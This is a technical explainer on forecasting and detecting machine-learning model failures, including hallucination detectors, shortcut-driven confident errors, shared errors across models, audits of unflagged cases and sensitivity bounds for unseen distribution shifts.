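| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
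|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy does worse than chance on repeated errors because these errors, by definition, show no disagreement, while some correct answers do. This definition does not put the other detectors at the same disadvantage, but their scores still drop by 7 to 19 points.

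Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their total. Tan and colleagues do not determine the causes, but suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be one.

### When a shortcut supplies the confidence

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created such errors on purpose. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject, employer and the employer's city. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise they drew the attribute at random. They then trained small language models on descriptions of 10,000 of these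 people, with ρ ranging from 0 to 0.9.

The detectors were tested by asking the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and 2,000 others with the same names except for a new middle name. The models had no facts about the second group, so any birthplace they gave was a *hallucination*, an invention presented as fact. The detectors were perplexity, two measures of the entropy of the token probabilities, a score based on the network's attention patterns, and a probe.

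Some of these detectors worked well when surnames carried no information. Their performance fell as ρ rose, and at ρ = 0.9 most were of little use. The result was the same when Wang and colleagues taught the invented facts to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. In a variant, they correlated an attribute with the wording of the question. Perplexity's AUROC was almost 1 without this correlation and fell sharply as the correlation grew stronger.

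A small calculation shows why confidence stops working. Suppose there are 100 cities. For a person the model has never encountered, the city that goes with the surname has probability

ρ + (1 − ρ) / 100

The model's confidence in a guess is 1 percent at ρ = 0 and about 90 percent at ρ = 0.9. For a person it has memorised, the model can be nearly certain in both cases. The gap in confidence between a memory and a guess therefore shrinks from 99 percentage points to about 10, and ordinary noise can easily hide a gap of that size.

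Wang and colleagues trained the models on added examples of unknown people, with "I don't know" as the right answer, but this did not solve the problem. When the surname tie was stronger, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people. They also answered fewer questions about known people correctly, mostly because they refused more of them. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

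Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for kernel regression, a method that predicts from similar training examples. Labels are +1 or −1. In one part of the input space, 99 percent of labels agree, so the average label there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 or its negative. In the rest, labels are random. The model's output is f(x), its confidence is |f(x)|, and the detector flags any input whose confidence is below a threshold. There are three cases:

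1. With a penalty on complexity, the model learns the pattern but forgets the random labels, so it is unsure even about training examples in the random part.
2. With an extremely narrow idea of similarity, it memorises every training example and outputs zero everywhere else. The detector then flags every new input, but the model can't predict anything new.
3. Some models memorise the training data and still generalise. With enough data, their confidence on new inputs in the patterned part approaches 0.98, so any lower threshold treats these inputs as familiar.

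The third case is the closest to a language model. Extending the theorem from kernels to real networks relies on an approximation for extremely wide networks, so the experiments are better evidence about language models than the theorem is.

Both the theorem and the surname test concern whether a detector can tell memories from guesses, which is different from whether it can detect wrong answers. In the patterned part of the theorem's input space, a confident guess is right 99 percent of the time. If the unknown people were real and came from the same population, a guess made from the surname with 90 percent confidence would be right nine times in ten. But if users mostly asked about people who did not fit the pattern, the model would still be 90 percent confident when only 30 percent of its guesses were right. This is a link shift for the detector, because the relation between confidence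 and error has changed.

### Associations in real questions

Nobody sets ρ in real text, so for their second test Wang and colleagues measured how strongly Wikipedia connects a question with the model's answer. They ran each question from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, ten times and took the most common answer. If A is the set of Wikipedia articles that mention the things in the question, and B the set that mentions the answer, the strength of the association is

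|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The association of "computer scientist" with the wrong answer is 0.0785, compared with 0.0099 for the right one.

Wang and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by this measure. As the association grew stronger, stated confidence and agreement among the ten answers both rose in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Higher confidence would be harmless if accuracy rose too, so the stronger evidence comes from the two smaller models, on which the researchers could run the full set of detectors. Every detector got worse at separating right from wrong answers as the association grew stronger, and in the top group most were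 barely better than chance. The groups may differ in other ways, such as question difficulty, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the surname experiment.

All four models are now old. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024 and GPT-5 from August 2025, and OpenAI has released several models since. Tests on newer models show mixed results for confidence:

- *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that most models' confidence was least reliable where it was highest. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error of only 0.008 at the highest confidence level.
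- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its confidence was far too high, but it tended to be higher for the problems it then solved.
- Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz about charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average confidence of 97.8 percent and was right 84.3 percent of the time. Fable 5 erred in the other direction, with 89.3 percent confidence and 97.1 percent accuracy.

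These tests do not vary the strength of an association, so they can't settle whether shortcuts still make newer models confident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) warns against assuming that models improve with each release. In its tests, larger models had more reliable confidence than smaller ones of the same generation, but one of Google's newest small models did worse than the previous generation.

### Absent variables and ignored ones

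If the input omits the variable that determines whether the model fails, as the driving agent's input omits the ambulance, all four signals are the same whether or not the ambulance is present. A probe, or a second model with the same inputs, can at best learn the failure rate for each input.

If the model ignores a variable that is in the input, the input still contains information that could help predict failures. The invented people are an example, because the question included their unfamiliar middle names. Anyone with a list of the 10,000 training names could have identified every invented person.

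Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, developed a detector for errors of this kind. In one of their questions, the model has to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the record label is more strongly associated with Clapton in the training data and outweighs the rest of the question.

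One detector removes each keyword in turn and measures how the model's preference between two answers changes. It then keeps an influential keyword out and repeats the measurements on the others. Removing the misleading keyword behind a wrong answer often lets the model recover the right one, whereas removing the decisive keyword behind a correct answer usually just leaves the model undecided. A classifier learns to distinguish these patterns.

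On questions about scientists for which Llama 3.1 8B had the necessary facts, this keyword-based detector had an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.518 for semantic entropy. When the test also included questions for which the model lacked the facts, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.794. A fact-checking method that could read the scientists' full profiles reached 0.987 on the same questions. Rearranging the information a model already has is useful when the model has failed to use some of it, but missing facts have to come from an outside source. The detector was also weaker on arithmetic problems, where errors can arise over many steps rather than from a single word. Its AUROC there was 0.747, compared with 0.790 for comparing repeated answers.

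### When a second model helps

A second model may use information in the input that the first one doesn't, or have learned facts that the first one lacks. In tests by Tan and colleagues, adding a second model's probe raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had a repeated error. Gorbett (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, proposes a simpler check, which needs no labels and measures how improbable the answer's text is under a second model.

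Such checks fail when both models are wrong in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

When two models are paired, the accuracy of the second matters more than whether it comes from a different family. Models with error rates of 10 and 5 percent would share an error on 0.5 percent of false claims if their errors were independent. Using one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. These correlations would raise the rate of shared errors to 2.9 and 2.2 percent. Among their 15 models,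 choosing a partner from another family lowered the rate only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, the rate rose slightly.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72, they share at least one error. But if both accept only the false claim, this check misses the error because their answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors from the models' internal activity. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar data sets and 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

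Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model at 90.5 percent, although 98.4 percent of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The 87 percent overlap is much higher than the 9.6 percent Tan and colleagues found, partly because it counts only models that were already wrong, and a multiple-choice question has few wrong options.

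### Distance from familiar images

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) presents CANARY, a detector that uses both an image classifier's confidence and the image's distance from the training data. The classifier represents each image as a list of numbers, 768 in one of the networks tested, and confidence reduces these to a single number. Around any image, small changes in 767 of the 768 directions leave the confidence practically unchanged, though some of those directions may still contain signs that something is wrong.

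CANARY works in four steps:

1. Remove the 512 directions in which correctly classified training images vary most, because confidence already reflects most of what they reveal about the class.
2. In what remains, measure the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance and the confidence into percentiles, s_r and s_m, using correctly classified validation images. Low values mean an unusual image or an unusually low confidence.
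4. Combine them as w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, with the weight w chosen on ordinary images.

Shin and Kim tested it on five networks under 77 shifts each. It ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of the 385 cases, and the three exceptions were within random variation. No other detector they tested was as dependable. But the gains were often small. The average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for the network with the best confidence scores and from 0.832 to 0.841 for a weaker one.

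None of the 77 shifts was designed to test a missing variable. Seventy-five were corruptions such as blur and noise at different strengths, and the other two were a set of natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel and a set of artistic renditions of familiar objects. Heavy blur can erase the detail that distinguishes two classes, so some of the failures may have involved missing information. But blur also makes an image look unusual, which a distance-based detector can measure. It couldn't do the same for a street with an ambulance if the agent can't represent the ambulance, because the street would look like any other.

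Shin and Kim acknowledge the same limit for their detector, which can't catch an image that is typical of the wrong class. A shortcut can cause this failure. If a bird classifier relies on the background, it may classify a land bird photographed over water as a typical water bird, with high confidence and a short distance. The 382 cases are good evidence that adding distance to confidence is safe under visible changes, but they don't resolve the problem shown by Wang and colleagues' results.

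### Shortcuts in choosing an algorithm

A model that forecasts another program's performance can also learn a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) studies programs that search for the lowest point of an unknown function. No search algorithm is best for every function, so engineers train a model to predict, from a sample of a function's values, which algorithm will do better on it.

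Some algorithms only compare values, asking whether one point is lower than another. Stretching the scale of the values unevenly, while keeping their order, leaves these algorithms' searches exactly as they were. Tanaka and colleagues use this in what they call the Rubber Ruler Test. They stretch the values of the test functions, recompute the features and check whether the predictions still hold. For two algorithms that only compare values, the R² was:

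| Features | Original functions | Stretched functions |
|---|---|---|
| All 59, computed from values | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 that stretching can't change | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All 59, computed from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Four other random stretches reduced the first model's R² even further, to between −0.04 and 0.13. The model still relied on the affected features, even though it had all 36 unaffected ones available. Also giving it the rank-based features did not help. Adding stretched copies to the training data raised the R² on stretched functions to 0.58, but performance on the original ones fell somewhat.

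The shortcut worked on the original test because the test functions were variants of the 24 used in training, and details of the scale helped the model recognise them. On entirely new functions, every version, including those without the shortcut, did worse than guessing the average.

Tanaka and colleagues conclude that such models should rely only on information that the algorithms use. That rule can be too strict for a failure predictor, as can the rule of using only causal features. Here, the function's full shape is a hidden cause, the scale of the sampled values is a proxy for it, and stretching that scale is a link shift. When nobody stretches the scale, using ranks lowers R² by 0.19.

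## Testing whether a failure forecast can be trusted

Normal use provides some evidence about a failure forecast without extra testing. When the driving agent asks for help near a large vehicle, the person who answers can see whether there is an ambulance, so the company soon learns how many warnings are false. But it learns nothing about the ambulances that arrive without a warning, which make up four in five of all ambulances once most of them are small.

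### Checking unflagged states at random

If unflagged states fail at a rate r, then for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure among randomly chosen ones, an engineer needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

labels from an oracle. On the original streets r is 0.23 percent, so n is about 1,320. Once most ambulances are small, r is 1.8 percent and about 170 labels are enough. The formula also works in reverse: if n labels turn up no failures, rates above about 3/n are unlikely.

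One failure in 170 labels is weak evidence that anything has changed, because the original streets would produce at least one failure 32 percent of the time. A better test is to label 300 unflagged states and raise an alarm if three or more fail. This test would detect the small ambulances 90 percent of the time and raise a false alarm on the original streets 3 percent of the time.

With labels from both flagged and unflagged states, the engineer can also estimate the share of failures that the flag catches. Nine failures among 500 unflagged states imply about 162 missed failures per 10,000 states. If checks of flagged states imply another 40 failures per 10,000, the flag catches about 20 percent of all failures.

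A second proxy can reduce the number of labels the audit needs. Suppose again that a bright colour appears in 90 percent of states with an ambulance and 10 percent of the others, independently of size. After the switch to small ambulances, unflagged states with a bright vehicle fail 14 percent of the time, so labelling 20 of them gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. But if the service also repaints its ambulances, this search will miss them. The audit must therefore also label some unflagged states chosen without regard to any proxy.

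Automated searches for errors don't remove the need for such checks. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for finding groups of errors, but warns that the tool could give engineers a false sense of security and that it is still critical to test on accurately labelled, representative data.

### Finding out why performance fell

An audit can show that a forecast has become worse without showing why. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a loss of performance into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and outcome. Let P be the old setting and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss at input x in each. The two can only be compared at inputs that occur in both settings, so the method defines a shared distribution S with density

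s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is high where both densities are high. The change in average loss is then

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first term changes only the inputs, from the old mix to the shared one. The middle term then changes only the relation, and the last term changes only the inputs again, from the shared mix to the new one.

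To estimate the terms, the engineer trains a classifier to predict which setting a case came from. If the two samples are the same size, the engineer weights each old case in proportion to the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case in proportion to the probability that it is old. Cases that could have come from either setting therefore count the most.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data by deliberately removing education from the features. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70 to 61 percent. The changed relation between the features and employment accounted for 6.29 percentage points of the drop, and two components of the change in inputs accounted for 0.78 and 1.35 points. When the researchers put education back and retrained the model on West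 Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland was 70 percent.

In another test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or younger lost 17.21 points on the general population because of unfamiliar inputs, and almost none because of a changed relation between inputs and outcome. The remedy was to add data on older people. When the training data included older people but too many young ones, reweighting the data was enough to raise accuracy from 69 to 80 percent.

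To diagnose a failure forecast, the loss has to measure the forecast rather than the agent. The agent fails in 2 percent of states both before and after ambulances become small, so its own failure rate shows no change to explain. The table instead uses the total penalty per 10,000 states when the agent asks for help at large vehicles and a failure is 50 times as bad as a request:

| Change | Rise in penalty | Old mix to shared mix | Changed relation | Shared mix to new mix |
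|---|---|---|---|---|
| More ambulances | 4,640 | 233 | 4,260 | 147 |
| Most ambulances are small | 6,860 | −66 | 6,933 | −7 |

The decomposition can't separate a latent shift, such as more ambulances, from a link shift, such as ambulances becoming small, since both change the failure rate at a given input. In both cases the changed relation explains more than 90 percent of the rise, but the two shifts need different fixes. If there are more ambulances, the engineer can multiply the predicted odds by a constant. If ambulances have become small, vehicle size has lost most of its predictive value and the agent needs another proxy.

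It also requires labels from the new setting and enough overlap between the inputs in the original and new settings. An easier first check is whether the outcome has become more or less frequent. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks. A model's accuracy on familiar data and the change in the outcome's frequency together explained 99 percent of the variation in accuracy on shifted data. This is a correlation, and methods designed for changes in outcome frequency did not remove it.

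More recent tools are designed to identify the features involved. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether any subgroup has suffered a large loss, then whether a shift in a few chosen features can account for the loss in every subgroup. This method can only attribute the loss to features in the data. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on credit scores, tests first for a change in the composition of borrowers and then for covariate shift, and attributes the remaining gap to "intrinsic model degradation". That label can mislead, because it would also apply to the employment model's loss of performance between West Virginia and Maryland, which happened only because the model lacked a variable.

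### Searching errors for a common feature

If the relation has changed, the engineer can look for something that the errors have in common. *Slice discovery* automates this search by grouping cases that resemble one another and on which the model does badly. Domino, the tool by Eyuboglu and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. A network trained on images and their captions turns each image into a list of numbers, z.
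2. A statistical model sorts the images into groups. Group j contributes P(j) · P(z | j) · [P(y | j) · P(ŷ | j)]^γ to the likelihood of an image with true class y and predicted class ŷ. The setting γ determines how much the type of error counts relative to resemblance.
3. The tool compares each group with thousands of phrases, which the network has also turned into numbers, and returns the closest phrase as a description.

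Domino is a method for finding groups on which a model does badly. Researchers tested it on 1,235 cases they had built so that they already knew the group. Domino found the group in 36 percent of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

The method's success depends on which network supplies the numbers. On photographs, using the classifier's own final layer instead of a general-purpose network made the groups nearly 15 points less accurate. A classifier's own layer is poorly suited to finding a variable that the classifier never learned to represent. The difference was much smaller when the classifier's errors came from a shortcut, probably because a classifier that relies on a shortcut also represents it.

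In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) show how much it helps to have a record of the cause. They trained models to detect enlarged hearts using very few side-view images of enlarged hearts, so the models did badly on side views. The hospital's records listed the view. When the search used only these records, 91 percent of the ten images that best fitted the discovered group belonged to the true group, compared with 62 percent when it used only the images.

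Searching the records alone worked poorly when the failure came from wrong training labels. In another test, Liu and colleagues reversed 30 percent of the positive labels for X-rays taken from the front. The search then reached only 36 percent, and more than half of its runs found no valid group. The most distinctive word in these tests was "portable", which was itself a proxy because in practice it indicates an X-ray taken from the front.

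People can also misread a correctly computed group. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to describe where an object detector failed, such as on broccoli on pizza. They then tested the descriptions on further images and counted one as correct if accuracy there was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general:

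| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Groups from Domino | 73% |
| Groups from another tool, PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. A description that fitted most of the images in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools often pick out only the failures within a category, as in the earlier example of zebras with people. For three quarters of the groups, the three students who saw the images did not all describe the same thing. An engineer should therefore treat a description as a hypothesis and check it on new cases, including ones that might contradict it.

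Newer methods group examples or describe the groups differently, but they still depend on a learned representation. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) starts from a pretrained network. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts each class's average representation so that the groups reflect an object's surroundings more than the object itself, then uses a vision-language model to describe each group in five words.

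None of these tests can find a variable if the representation contains no information about it. If the data contain only vehicle size, then after the switch to small ambulances, every group of states defined by size has a failure rate between 1.8 and 3.9 percent, apart from chance variation. Raw camera recordings might still show flashing lights, so a search should use the richest data available rather than the agent's own features.

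### Asking whether experts know more

An expert's judgement can reveal that a variable is missing even if nobody knows which one. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turn this idea into a statistical test. Let X be the recorded features, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction. If the expert knows nothing relevant beyond the features, then Y and Ŷ are independent given X. The test has four steps:

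1. Pair up cases with the same features, or nearly the same.
2. In each pair, swap the expert's two predictions with probability one half.
3. Repeat this many times and count the expert's errors in each shuffled version.
4. Compare the results with the real number of errors. If shuffling almost always makes the predictions worse, the expert was using information that the features lack.

They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to help decide whether to admit such patients. The score uses nine features, but these do not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and which a doctor can ask about. The outcome was whether the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

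Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2. In the other 956 pairs, both patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so the swap made no difference. If the doctors had no information beyond these features, each of the 44 swaps that made a difference would have been equally likely to add or remove errors, and the probability of a split at least this favourable to the doctors would be about 6 in 100 billion.

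The doctors had this information, even though they were right for only 55 percent of patients, compared with 79 percent for a rule that admits everyone with a score above 7. They admitted many patients who turned out not to need admission, but they missed only about 1 percent of those who did, while the rule missed 27 percent. An engineer who compared only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the doctors had nothing to add.

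The same test works for a failure forecast. X is what the agent observes, Y is whether it fails, and Ŷ is a safety driver's guess of Y, made before the outcome. If the driver can tell apart streets that look identical to the agent, the agent lacks a variable. The test requires that the guess not influence the outcome, which Alur and colleagues list as a limitation. A negative result proves little, because the driver may lack the same information or the sample may be too small. With only 100 pairs of patients, the p-value was 0.061. The test also becomes impractical with many features, because close matches are hard to find.

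Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that even real expertise is useful for a decision only if it can change the decision. At a cost ratio of 50, the agent should ask when the risk of failure is above 2 percent. In an unflagged state on the original streets, a hint that multiplies the odds of failure by 5 raises the risk from 0.23 to 1.1 percent, so the agent still shouldn't ask. A hint that multiplies the odds by 10 raises the risk to 2.2 percent, so the agent should ask.

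Shah and colleagues define the value of an expert's signal h for a case x as

E[V(b_xh) − r · b_xh]

where b_xh is the list of outcome probabilities after the signal, V is the expected reward of the best action under those probabilities, and r · b_xh is the expected reward of keeping the original action. The value is zero unless some possible signal would change the best action.

The test used 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists and five conditions, which makes 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When missed disease and false alarms counted equally, radiologists who improved the predictions more also tended to improve decisions more, with an average correlation of 0.48. When false alarms counted five times as much as missed disease, the estimated value was zero throughout in 18 of the 25 combinations. It was also zero for 97 percent of the cases where radiologist and model disagreed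 most.

This rule works well for choosing which cases to send to an expert but badly for choosing which cases to audit, because it relies on the forecast's own probabilities. If ambulances have become small, the rule will underestimate the value of checking the unflagged states. In one simulation by Shah and colleagues, shifting the model's log-odds by 1 made the method report value where there was none about 50 percent of the time, up from zero.

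### Bounding the effect of an unseen change

Unlabelled data can't reveal some shifts, and labels may arrive too late. *Sensitivity analysis* is a way to find how large an unseen change would have to be to make a forecast or decision wrong. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Cornfield and colleagues in 1959. Tan's 2006 version sets a limit on how far an unrecorded variable can change the odds that someone received a treatment.

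The same kind of limit works for failure forecasts. Suppose that within a group of states that look alike, the odds of the hidden cause can rise by at most a factor Γ. If the agent fails exactly when the hidden cause is present, and the group's failure rate is now q, the worst possible rate is

Γq / (1 − q + Γq)

For unflagged states in the ambulance example, q is 0.23 percent:

| Factor Γ | Worst failure rate | Where the factor comes from |
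|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23% | No change |
| 3 | 0.68% | An assumed limit |
| 5.4 | 1.2% | Ambulances rise from 2 to 10 percent of states |
| 8 | 1.8% | Most ambulances become small |
| 9 | 2.0% | Asking becomes worthwhile if a failure is 50 times as bad as a request |

An engineer who assumed a factor of 3 would have expected a failure rate of at most 0.68 percent, but the actual rate was more than a percentage point higher once ambulances became small. The decision not to ask in unflagged states is safer than the forecast, because it remains correct for any factor up to 9. If a failure were 200 times as bad as a request, the decision would change at a factor of only 2.2.

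Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, use a similar limit to train models on data in which some people are less likely to appear than others, as when people who distrust health authorities ignore a health survey. The chance of selection may vary by any amount with observed features, but among people with the same features it may differ from their average by at most a factor of Γ. The worst case gives the largest losses a weight of Γ and the rest a weight of 1/Γ, and the method chooses the model with the lowest loss under those weights. For rare failures this limit is almost the same as a limit on the odds, and with Γ = 3 both give a worst rate of 0.68 percent for the unflagged states. For large vehicles, this limit gives a worst rate of 47 percent and the odds limit gives 36 percent.

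Limiting only the unexplained part of the differences keeps Γ small, because a single limit on all differences would also have to cover the observed ones, which the model can already take into account. In an example by Sahoo and colleagues, a model trained under an overall limit became more cautious for one group but not for another, although the data for both could be biased in the same way.

Edmonds and colleagues apply the idea to scores used to decide who gets scarce help, such as housing. Caseworkers often act on things they learn in conversation and never record, so a score fitted to past decisions can rank some people too low. The new method looks for the score that does best in the worst case consistent with the recorded data. On partly simulated data, it reduced the error in predicted probabilities by up to 28.9 percent compared with traditional methods and up to 9.8 percent compared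 with the best existing method.

### Choosing a plausible bound

The hard part is deciding how large a change to allow for. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, propose to calibrate the bound by hiding variables that are known. Their worst-case loss is

adjusted loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

where the adjusted loss already corrects for observed shifts, and σ and ν can be computed from the data. C_Y measures how much the omitted variables would help to predict the model's loss, C_D how much they would help to tell the old setting from the new one, and ρ how closely the two effects go together. If the omitted variables don't affect the loss, or are distributed the same way in both settings, the added term is zero. To find plausible values, the engineer removes some known features and measures how much they would have contributed.

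In a test with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on altered mathematics problems, correcting only for observed shifts overestimated performance. The overestimate was larger when the alterations changed a problem's logic than when they changed only surface details. But when Lin and colleagues trained models against an assumed worst case and made it more severe by raising ρ · C_Y · C_D, performance on new data first improved and then declined. The best value of this product was about 0.8 for rating emotion in text and 0.06 for detecting hate speech, so a bound that suits one task can be far too cautious for another.

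*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on language models that stand in for consumers in surveys, suggests using the observed shift in features as a guide to how much the relation between features and outcome has changed. It cites a 2025 finding by Jin and colleagues that changes in this relation are typically no larger than changes in the features. The small ambulances would be an exception, because the share of large vehicles falls only from 11.6 to 10.2 percent, changing the odds by a factor of about 1.16, while the odds of an ambulance in unflagged states rise eightfold.

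Past experience can mislead in the same way. A company whose cities have differed only in how common ambulances are might have seen these odds vary by a factor of 5.4, and would set its limit too low for a new type of ambulance. Random labels give a limit that doesn't depend on this history. If 500 unflagged states contain no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.6 percent, so the factor was probably no higher than about 2.6 while the engineer was collecting the labels.
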